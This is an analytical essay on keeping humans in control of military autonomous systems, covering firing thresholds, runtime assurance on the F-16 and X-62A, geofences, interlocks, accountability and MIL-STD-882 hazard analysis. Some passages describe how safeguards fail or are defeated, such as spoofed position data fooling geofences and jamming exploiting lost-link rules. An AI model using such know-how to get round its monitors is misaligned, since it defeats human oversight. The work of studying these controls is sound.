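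Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, so a human reviewer can add safety without redoing the machine's work. For example, a reviewer could discover a school in an online business listing without repeating the analysis that put the site on a list of 1,000 targets. The article also argues that human review either repeats the machine's work, which saves little time, or adds little safety. This is true only where no quick, independent check exists.

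Missile and drone defence are the hardest cases for a default of inaction. If 40 attack drones arrive within a minute and an officer needs 5 seconds to approve each interception, he can approve only 12, and the other 28 get through. Another article in The Cipher Brief, on Ukraine, describes Octopus, an interceptor drone Ukraine designed for such attacks. Octopus finds and destroys Russian drones in flight under rules of engagement that people set beforehand, and nobody has to approve each interception.

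Whether to fire before anyone can check depends on the chance q that the target is a real threat, the loss L if a real threat gets through, and the loss W if the crew fires at something harmless. Firing at once is better when

q × L > (1 − q) × W, or q > W ÷ (L + W)

Suppose a missile would kill 20 people on a ship. If the unidentified object might instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, the ship's crew should be at least 91% sure it is a missile before firing. If it might be a friendly jet with two people on board, the threshold falls to about 9%. If the only alternative is an uncrewed drone, a mistaken shot kills nobody, so almost any suspicion is enough. This is why Octopus is easier to justify than an automatic weapon that fires at crewed aircraft.

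The 9% threshold helps to explain why frightened crews fire, but q has to account for how common real threats are. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so a vague sign of a missile should have left q very low. The formula also assumes that a threat is certain to get through if the crew waits. If five more seconds would let a second sensor check and still leave time to intercept, the crew should wait.

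Oktenli's rule that permission should depend on what an action affects could cover all this, but he grades actions mainly by the harm they might do. A designer also has to consider the harm of doing nothing. Waiting usually does little harm when the action is a planned strike on a building, so inaction is the right default. For close defence against drones, the better default is for the system to fire within narrow limits, with a person able to stop it.

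### Writing the commander's intent into the machine

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that final human approval comes too late for a different reason. By then, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person little choice. Requiring a person to approve every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI useful. They propose instead translating the commander's intent into constraints and priorities that the software applies throughout the operation.

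They describe the machine's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), of slow and fast changes. The slow components represent lasting matters such as the commander's intent and policy, and the fast ones reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to priorities and risk. The result, S(f), is what the system actually does. Confusingly, the caption to their diagram defines S(f) as supervisory constraints.

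The analogy leaves out the difficult parts. Nobody can assign a frequency to the rule that a drone must not hit a school, and a single fast decision to fire can do more harm than months of slow drift. Intent is most useful when events have overtaken the plan, but a weighting chosen before the battle is least likely to fit then.

Annett and Giordano (2026) take a more practical approach in *Losing the Loop*, dividing autonomy into five levels, from software that only sorts data to systems that direct themselves across complex environments. At the lower levels, a person makes the decision and should question the machine's output. At the higher levels, people exercise authority through design, testing and prior authorisation. Annett and Giordano argue that the risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They also propose mandatory human checkpoints at set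 escalation thresholds and logs that investigators can audit, a position close to Oktenli's.

Annett and Giordano would embed the controls in the system's own logic, but Oktenli expects an enemy to manipulate any safeguard placed there. His caution is sensible for limits that can be stated exactly, such as an area, a deadline or a ban on firing near a hospital, and these belong in a simple, separate mechanism. Broader guidance, such as a preference for stopping the rockets without blocking the only road out of town, is too complicated for such a mechanism, so designers would have to put it in the software and accept that it protects less.

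### How volume wears down approval

A high volume of detections can leave people little time to review each one. According to The Cipher Brief's article on the war in Ukraine, Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, while people still validate the targets, allocate ammunition and manage escalation. That peak averages about 71 identifications an hour, day and night. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, a modest figure assumed here for illustration, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. Ten people working the same hours would have two minutes for each identification.

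Ukraine has trouble finding even ten. Its front-line units are at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. This shortage makes automation more attractive but leaves fewer people to check it.

These figures do not prove that Ukrainian officers approve targets blindly. The 12,000 are identifications, and Ukraine lacks the weapons to strike them all, so officers make far fewer decisions to fire. The article also gives no error rate for their approvals. The volume may do more harm earlier, when the software ranks the identifications. Nobody can examine all 12,000 closely, so the ranking largely determines which ones a person considers, as Annett and Giordano fear.

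The article recommends that armies write a short statement for each type of mission explaining where people are involved in the process, why, and what drawbacks the arrangement has for speed, survival and the risk of escalation. They should require approval of individual actions only for slow, high-stakes decisions. This is sound advice because a reviewer's attention is limited. An officer who no longer has to approve every interception of a drone has more time to study a strike on a building.

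Shekh and colleagues surveyed the literature in *Operator Decision-Making in the Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) and found very little research on operational decisions to deploy such weapons. Most claims about what commanders will do under pressure therefore rest on accidents, laboratory tasks and argument.

### Whether a machine may refuse or overrule

The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which excludes software, so a machine has no authority of its own to refuse orders. But Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to break off an attack, or request more input, if it cannot stay within the limits its commander and operator intended. A drone that will not fire outside its permitted area is carrying out the commander's earlier order. Such a refusal rests on authority the commander delegated, and it is legitimate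 if the commander knows about the limit and somebody has the power to lift it.

Refusal is harder to justify when it depends on the machine's own judgement of the target. Suppose the operator in the lorry case orders an attack, but the drone's software now classifies the vehicle as a civilian lorry. Past accidents support letting the drone hold fire. The crew of USS Vincennes rejected the combat system's correct identification of the airliner, and if the system had been able to delay the launch, it might have saved everyone on the plane. But if a Patriot had been able to overrule a doubtful crew and fire, the Tornado shootdown would have been harder to prevent.

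A machine should therefore be able to delay an attack and require a second review, but not to start an attack over a person's objection. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders and can defend a refusal in court. Because a machine cannot do this, its refusal should refer the decision to another person rather than settle it. Even so, an enemy who learns what causes the drone to delay will disguise launchers accordingly. Devices that take the controls from a pilot about to hit the ground do overrule people, but only for a few seconds and for a single purpose that every pilot shares.

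The manufacturer may also want a say. The White House memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rules out a secret off switch, but the memorandum is less clear about a model that its maker has openly trained to decline certain requests. A commander needs to know about such refusals before an operation, because a targeting assistant that stops during a missile attack could be as dangerous as one that gives bad advice.

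### Who answers for the result

In August 2009, an American platoon leader in Afghanistan authorised his men to fire on what he believed were enemy fighters. They hit the wrong position and wounded two fellow Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), the officer recalls that radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners had all pointed to the same conclusion, and that he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks that AI might have flagged a contradiction that day, but he opposes letting a machine make lethal decisions in close ground combat. His account shows the accountability that armies would lose if nobody could take responsibility for a decision to fire, though it is not evidence that people judge better than machines, since he judged wrongly.

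Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known of crimes by forces under his effective control and failed to take all reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, known as command responsibility, fits autonomous weapons badly because it depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and software cannot have the mental state that a crime requires. A prosecutor would usually have to show that the commander himself did wrong, for example by sending a weapon into a town when he knew that it could not tell lorries from launchers.

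Some philosophers conclude that nobody may be responsible. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", arguing that it is unjust to hold people responsible for the actions of learning machines that they could not sufficiently control. Defenders of the present system reply that someone always chose to use the weapon. Directive 3000.09 reflects this second view. It requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and it keeps department personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI.

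Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that liability in a mixed team should depend on how its members interacted. They imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because his sensor drones have classified the vehicles as military targets. Having a human in the loop does not prevent the error. Whether the pilot is to blame would depend on details such as whether he could see the drones' images, whether he had reason to doubt them and how long he had to decide. This approach is better than a fixed rule, though it makes outcomes hard to predict.

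The person nearest the trigger may also be blamed for faults elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator may absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers. The Gettysburg case partly fits, because investigators criticised the captain's decision while the ship's identification system had a software fault that the Navy later found across its ships. But the investigators also found that sailors had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, so the blame was not simply misplaced. Operators may not expect to be blamed, since Schelble and colleagues found that people feel less responsible when their advice comes from an AI.

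Comparing the time an operator had with the time he needed is a fairer test of responsibility than how close he was to the trigger. If the procedure needed 37 seconds and the operator had 30, he could not have stopped the attack. More responsibility then falls on the officer who kept the abort authority for himself and on the officials who approved a weapon that needed such a procedure. If the operator held the authority and needed only 22 seconds, an investigator can reasonably ask why he did not use it. To apply this test, investigators need a record of when each piece of information reached the operator, when he understood it, and what he was allowed to do at that moment. A log can supply the first and third, but investigators can learn when he understood the information only from the operator himself.

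## Technical limits on what the autonomous teammate can do

An operator who needs 22 seconds to stop an attack cannot prevent a drone collision that is two seconds away. Engineers can instead limit the machine in advance so that it cannot take certain actions, whatever its software commands. Some limits are crude, such as a geographic boundary or a timer. Runtime assurance is more refined, letting an advanced controller operate until the last moment at which a simpler one could still recover safely. These limits work best when they are enforced outside the controller, as in Oktenli's permission mechanism, because engineers then do not have to predict everything the controller might do.

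### How runtime assurance works

The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. A monitor predicts the system's state one step later, then simulates a backup controller taking over from there. The proposed action goes ahead if the backup could still reach safety; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

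Let x be the system's present state, such as its position and speed, and u the proposed action. The predicted next state is x′ = F(x, u). Let b(i, x′) be the state after the backup has controlled the system for i steps from x′. A is the set of states that break no limit, and B is a smaller set within A where the backup can keep the system indefinitely. The monitor looks N steps ahead and allows u only if

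b(i, x′) ∈ A for every i from 0 to N − 1, and b(N, x′) ∈ B

The controller may take a proposed action only if the backup could then bring the system to a state where it will stay safe, without breaking any limit on the way.

Suppose a small drone flies towards a border at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the drone covers 2 metres between checks. At 43 metres from the border, the drone would still have 41 metres left at the next check, so it flies on. At 41 metres, it would have only 39 left at the next check, so the backup brakes at once and the drone stops a metre short of the border. A simpler device that braked only at the border would stop the drone 40 metres inside the neighbouring country.

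The monitor approves an action only after finding a way for the backup to keep the system safe from the state that action leads to. If the monitor rejects the next action, the backup can therefore still take over. This works for each successive action, but only if the system starts in a state from which the backup can save it. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers may have the backup finish in a circle that the aeroplane can fly safely for as long as its fuel lasts.

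The monitor does not need to know how the primary controller reaches its decisions. Engineers can therefore replace a neural network without verifying the monitor again, which makes the method attractive for AI. But they need to know a good deal about everything else:

- how the vehicle responds to commands
- which limits matter, expressed in quantities that its sensors can measure
- a backup manoeuvre that works, and a state in which the vehicle can safely remain
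- where the obstacles are, and how far they could move in the meantime

A mistake in any of these can invalidate the guarantee. The prediction also becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. Designers can allow for this by simulating a range of possible futures and requiring all of them to be safe, but this restricts what the controller can do. The monitor can also miss hazards if it checks too few points along the predicted path. For a jet flying at 250 metres per second, checks at half-second intervals are 125 metres apart, which is wide enough to miss a narrow ridge.

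Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would be enough, because runtime assurance adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for a cyberattack.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He could not respond to a cockpit voice warning to pull up or to his instructor, who was watching from another aircraft and shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

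Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and hands back control once the aircraft will clear the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, point out that the system contains no machine learning. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, although a computer might find a better escape in a particular valley. Engineers could verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognised it from their training.

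The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off, and can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for flying low. The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

Because Auto GCAS must do no harm, it must not act in certain situations, including refuelling in the air, flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and the failure of a subsystem it depends on. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Its fail-safe state is therefore to do nothing and leave the pilot flying. This is a good choice for crewed aircraft because pilots are usually conscious, but it would be a poor one for an uncrewed aircraft, where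 a failed monitor would leave sole control to the software it was meant to restrain.

Unnecessary takeovers were the main threat to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would just scrape the ground. They used the results to set a criterion that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

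Waiting until an alert pilot would have pulled up also reduces false alarms, because the system then takes over mainly from pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. If it acted ten seconds before impact, most of its takeovers would interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway. A weapon's monitor can rarely reduce false alarms this way, because an operator about to attack the wrong lorry may be fully alert.

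Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in 103 flights during development. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 pull-ups, and test flights do not cover every situation in service.

The results since then are better evidence. Hobbs and Li reported in 2023 that the system had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since entering service in autumn 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same figures. An older page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which cause 75% of F-16 fatalities.

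A count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent, and it depends on someone's judgement of what would have happened without the system. In two cases over Nevada, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, according to Popular Science, though the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving their lives. That judgement is easy to accept, since neither pilot could have helped if his aircraft had hit the ground before he regained consciousness. Few other safeguards for human-autonomy teams have such direct evidence that they have saved lives.

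### When AI flies the aircraft

Auto GCAS protects aircraft from human pilots' errors. The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has let engineers test similar protection with AI at the controls. In 2023, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against piloted F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

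The aircraft also had automatic "safety trips". Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team had left these in place and that they protected the aircraft very well. He said that every test flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16. This is evidence that the arrangement as a whole was safe, but not necessarily that the AI was, since the trips may be part of the reason the safety pilots did not have to intervene.

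The dogfighting AI is an example of why limits have to be written down. It learned to fight in billions of simulations, where it consistently beat human pilots. A human pilot would know to bring the aircraft home without being told. But the simulations contained no rule against breaking the aircraft by overloading it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, and the team had to add such rules before live flights.

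In September 2024, the same aircraft flew with a smoother form of runtime assurance, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call Guardrails. It does not switch abruptly from one controller to the other but mixes their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin of safety shrinks, λ rises towards 1. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area.

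In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet, dive through a floor of 18,700 feet and bank into forbidden airspace. Guardrails stopped him each time. But the aircraft briefly exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the engineers' model simplified how its controls behaved. It also bobbed when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor. The engineers could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from him, but they chose not to.

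The overshoots were harmless, but they show that the mathematical guarantee applies only to the model of the aircraft. No AI flew in these tests, so they provide less evidence about AI than the aircraft's history might suggest. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter with a neural network controlling an X-62A, but only in simulation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzed the safety of a planned flight test of a neural network and required a human safety pilot ready to take over at any time, even though runtime assurance was already in place to prevent collisions.

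Uncrewed aircraft carry no safety pilot, so their automatic limits must also provide the protection that pilot would have given. General Atomics has flown its YFQ-42A, a drone designed to accompany fighters, for more than four hours on autonomy software while a person on the ground sent only mission-level commands, according to Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*.

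### When the safeguard fails without warning

People may pay less attention once they know that a mechanism is protecting them. In a 2024 Georgia Tech study, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested this with 28 people in a simulated surveillance aircraft. Participants classified ships while an automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within weapons range. In one condition, the automated pilot followed a fixed route and the participant had to steer it around the danger. In the other, the automated pilot avoided enemy ships by itself, using a form of runtime assurance.

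With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage in either condition. With more and faster ships, automatic avoidance reduced the damage, but missions took longer. It also made the crews' scores more consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the middle half of scores spanned 0.057 with automatic avoidance and 0.163 without it. A commander with inexperienced crews might value that consistency as much as a better average.

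But sometimes the enemy ships' danger zones overlapped and the software could find no safe course. It flew on into the danger without any warning, and participants who did not notice and steer away took damage. The researchers treat this as over-reliance. The design deserves at least as much of the blame, because the monitor had detected the failure but displayed nothing. A better design would have sounded an alarm and switched to the least harmful course.

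Agbeyibor and colleagues also report that participants knew less about their surroundings when the automated pilot avoided ships for them. In the busy missions, 70.3% passed a question about the situation with the fixed route and 44.4% with automatic avoidance. But the questions differed. With the fixed route, for example, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, while with automatic avoidance they had to say which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may be harder, so the gap is weak evidence that the safeguard made people less attentive. The silent failures are stronger evidence that a crew needs to know at once when its protection has stopped working.

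### Boundaries, timers and locks

Most military systems rely on simpler limits, which need no prediction of the machine's path. Each stops a particular kind of error.

| Limit | Error it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic boundary, or geofence | The drone strays or follows a target out of its area | The drone has false position data, or someone drew the boundary wrongly |
| Time limit | The drone acts on permission that is out of date | The clock is wrong, or time runs out in the middle of a necessary action |
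| Lost-link rule | The drone continues unsupervised after losing contact | An enemy triggers the rule by jamming, or the programmed response is dangerous |
| Weapon interlock | A weapon fires by accident or too early | A stuck sensor satisfies the lock, or the lock blocks a valid shot |
| Remote termination | A runaway drone keeps flying | Jamming blocks the command, or an enemy forges it |
| Two-person control | One person makes a mistake or acts maliciously | Both people rely on the same false information, or one is missing |

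A geofence depends on accurate data about the drone's position. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift the reported position by two kilometres, a drone one kilometre outside its area may register as one kilometre inside. A safety margin of 100 metres covers ordinary errors but not deliberate deception, so the drone also needs a source of position data that the enemy cannot alter in the same way, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. Sensors cannot correct a boundary that was entered wrongly, so if an officer swaps two digits in a coordinate, the drone will stay within the wrong area. Similarly, a ban on attacking schools would not have protected the school in Minab, because the database listed it as a military site.

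Limits can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit a mountain, and steering round it could mean crossing a border. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross the border. Another design checks both limits together and may find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more to build and takes longer. A commander should know before takeoff which limit takes priority, since crossing some borders could start a war.

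A timer is useful partly because it works without position data. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and must land after ten minutes can travel at most 18 kilometres, not counting wind, even if an enemy has falsified its position data. The timer should run on the drone's own clock, because an enemy who can forge satellite signals can also forge the time they carry. A small fuel load limits the distance even if the clock fails.

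Designers must choose in advance which fail-safe state a drone enters if it loses its communications link. It might return to base, circle until contact resumes, land, or finish its task. A returning drone may fly over a friendly air-defence battery that cannot identify it. Circling keeps the drone available but uses fuel and makes it an easy target. Finishing the task makes sense for a missile already on its way to a confirmed enemy launcher, but very little for a drone still looking for one. The Pentagon wrote part of this distinction into Directive 3000.09 in 2012, which bars uncrewed platforms with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets by themselves if they lose communications.

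An enemy can exploit whatever fail-safe behavior the designers choose. If every drone goes home when it loses contact, the enemy can drive them all away by jamming their signals. Designers could instead give the flight controls and the weapon different fail-safe states, so that a drone that loses contact continues to scout inside its permitted area with its weapon locked. Jamming would then pause the drone's attacks without forcing it to leave.

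Remote termination has a similar weakness, because a runaway drone has often lost the link that would carry the command. In September 2009, operators lost control of an American Reaper drone over Afghanistan as it headed for the border, and the US Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down. Designers can instead make the drone destroy itself or land unless it regularly receives a signal to continue. This works when the link is dead, but it also lets anyone with a strong enough jammer bring the drone down, possibly in a populated area.

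An interlock is a physical or electronic lock that blocks an action until certain conditions are met. For example, it might keep a drone's firing circuit disconnected until the drone is inside its assigned area and an operator has consented. The interlock's sensors should be separate from the targeting software. Otherwise, if the software mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a target, the same error will release the interlock. Crews may also disable an interlock that blocks too many valid shots, just as pilots might have switched off the Auto GCAS collision-avoidance system if it had intervened too often.

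Two-person control protects best against a single person who is confused, malicious or under threat. In American underground missile control centres, two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. Two-person control does not help if both people rely on the same false report, so in a drone team the second person should have a different source of information, such as the patrol's own view of the vehicle.

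### Why the ground is easier to avoid than an unlawful target

Auto GCAS works so well partly because its designers could state exactly what to avoid. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays more than a set buffer above the terrain. Surveyors map the terrain years in advance, it hardly changes, and an enemy can hide it from the system only by tampering with the map or the navigation data. Hitting the terrain is always wrong, and the only normal reason to fly so close to it is to land, which the designers handled with a separate rule.

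Nobody can write such a formula for an unlawful target. Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and even an attack on a military target is unlawful if it would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. A camera can record the shape of a lorry but not why its driver is there or how much destroying it would help the campaign. Whether a target is lawful can also change in seconds. A soldier who clearly surrenders becomes protected, and a school from which soldiers are firing may lose its protection, though any children inside remain protected.

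The backup action is often simple. A drone that may be about to attack the wrong people can usually hold fire, which is easier than pulling an F-16 out of a dive. Deciding when to switch to it is harder, because the monitor must detect that the target is wrong. If it could do so reliably, the designers could use the same test to choose targets.

Designers can still enforce the parts of the law that they can state exactly. They can bar a weapon from striking within 200 metres of a listed hospital, or outside an area that people have recently checked for civilians. Such rules would prevent some unlawful attacks, but a drone could obey all of them and still kill a man loading pipes.

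### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons have for decades faced the conflict between preventing wrongful action and ensuring necessary action. Engineers call their goal the "always/never" requirement: the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. Most devices that help meet one half of the requirement make the other half harder to meet. For example, a coded lock stops a thief from using the weapon, but it also stops a legitimate crew that has not received the code.

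In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through several steps towards detonation as it fell, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. Designers afterwards added "strong links", which block electrical power unless they receive a unique signal, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire so that the bomb cannot work. Disabling the bomb is the right fail-safe state because the country has other bombs, while one accidental explosion could destroy a city.

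A designer who uses multiple locks has to trade one kind of error, allowing shots that should not happen, against another, blocking shots that should. If three locks fail independently, and each makes either error 1% of the time, the overall error rates depend on how many locks must open to allow a shot.

| Rule for firing | Wrongful shots allowed | Necessary shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One lock only | 1% | 1% |
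| All three locks must open | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any one of the three is enough | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of the three must open | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring all three locks to open makes sense for a planned strike on a building, because the commander can usually try again. But in missile defence, if 40 missiles approached a base, that rule would on average let one or two through because a lock failed to open. If any one lock were enough, the base would almost never miss a missile for this reason, but if the system mistook 100 friendly aircraft for missiles over a campaign, it would shoot down about three of them. Requiring any two of the three locks keeps both kinds of error rare.

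These figures assume that each lock uses different evidence. Many aircraft carry three or four copies of important equipment and use the majority result, but Hobbs and Li warn that redundancy may not be the best safeguard for AI, which can fail in unfamiliar ways. Three copies of one neural network would make the same mistakes. Better locks for a missile-defence battery would separately check an object's measured speed, its response to an identification challenge and a track from a distant radar.

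In 2003, Patriot fired at friendly aircraft, including a Tornado, when it should have held fire. It has also failed to fire when it needed to. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the battery's timing had drifted by roughly a third of a second, so its software looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

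No single fail-safe state would have suited both cases, but a battery can have different ones for different targets. If its identification equipment fails, it could stop firing automatically at anything flying at aircraft speed but continue to engage objects far too fast to be aircraft. If its two sources of speed data disagree, it could alert the crew and request cover from a neighbouring battery while the crew finds out why. If its timing drifts, the safest response is to restart before the next missile arrives, when another battery can take over.

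## Hazard analysis, testing and accident investigation

Technical specialists knew that the Patriot's timing drifted before the Scud hit the barracks at Dhahran in 1991. According to Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review* study of software and military accidents *Machine Failing*, they had written a software patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect any crew to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Automatic limits and stop orders act during an operation, while hazard analysis and testing should catch such a fault beforehand, and accident investigation should keep it from killing people in another unit.

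### Combining severity with probability

MIL-STD-882, the US military's system-safety standard, gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level. Together they determine a risk level. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of revision E, contains this matrix:

| Probability in the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
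| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: generally less than one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", covers hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot eliminate a hazard, so a catastrophic hazard stays at medium risk or above until designers remove it.

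A hazard rating for a single drone can understate the risk to an army that buys a thousand. If each drone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking friendly troops during its service life, the chance that at least one of the thousand will do so is about 39%. The standard allows for this by describing a remote hazard as unlikely for a single item but reasonable to expect somewhere in a fleet.

Engineers must consider remedies in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard, then redesign the system to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add a device such as an interlock, then add a warning. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A programme that responds to every fault in its targeting software by asking operators to be more careful skips the remedies it should consider first.

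An official must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. The standard leaves the choice of official to a Pentagon acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02. Under the 2015 version, the programme manager could accept medium and low risks, but serious risks required a programme executive officer and high risks required the service's top acquisition official. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users, at the same level as the accepting official, must also agree. Users such as a patrol working beside a drone are therefore represented in the decision, but civilians on the road are not.

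### More autonomy, more scrutiny

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of past failures, but newly written software has no such records. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has. The table shows how much work each category of control requires if a failure could kill somebody. The drone examples are hypothetical.

| Software control category | Example | Required work |
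|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone to detect an error and intervene safely | The drone picks a vehicle and fires at once | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or shows a warning that an operator must act on immediately | The drone starts an attack that a separate device can still block | Same as category 1 |
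| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: needs a person or another controller to complete the command, and has several independent safeguards | The drone proposes a target, and the operator checks it with another camera before firing | Same, without the analysis of code |
| 4. Influential: informs a decision, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | The drone suggests where to search | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
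| 5. No safety impact | A program records fuel purchases | None |

If a programme skips the work required for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. A programme can still field unexamined software, but a named official must be responsible for that decision.

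The categories depend on the time available, not on job titles. A human on the loop does not qualify a drone for category 2 if he needs 37 seconds to stop an attack and has only 30. Category 3 is also easy to claim wrongly because it requires independent safeguards. A targeting program lacks these if its reviewers all consult the same old database, as they did before the Minab strike.

### The Naval Postgraduate School's objection

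Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School doubt that the standard can handle teams with advanced autonomy. In *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from CRUSER, the school's robotics consortium, they write that no current method links the conditions a whole system must always satisfy to software requirements that engineers can verify. One such condition might be that the team never attacks a vehicle unless somebody has positively identified it. Engineers can write part of this condition into the software that controls when the drone fires. But the condition also depends on what the operator sees, whether he believes it and how much time he has, and engineers can't verify these the way they verify software.

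Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the school, gives a fuller list of possible failures in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (2022). Some involve no broken part, such as when operators trust the system too much or ignore it. Many causes arise before the system is fielded, including training data that lack rare situations or carry wrong labels. Such causes make the standard's strictest requirement, the analysis of code, less effective, because a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from the data that trained it. An engineer could read every line of its program without learning that it mistakes pipes for rocket tubes.

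Johnson recommends "metacognition", in which an AI system estimates its own uncertainty, recognises unfamiliar situations and hands control to a person. But such a system would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence, as would a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs.

The consortium's summary is meant to promote research, and it gives no example of a system that passed the standard's checks and then failed. The standard already includes an instruction to examine human interfaces, so it mainly lacks a method for doing so. Officials seem to accept that it needs work, since a technical working group had listed 62 gaps in it by 2024. Revision E is still in use, however, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in a safety supplement that May.

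### Looking for unsafe interactions

A traditional hazard analysis examines how each component could fail and what would follow. It could miss the danger in the lorry case, because the camera, the radio link and the missile all work.

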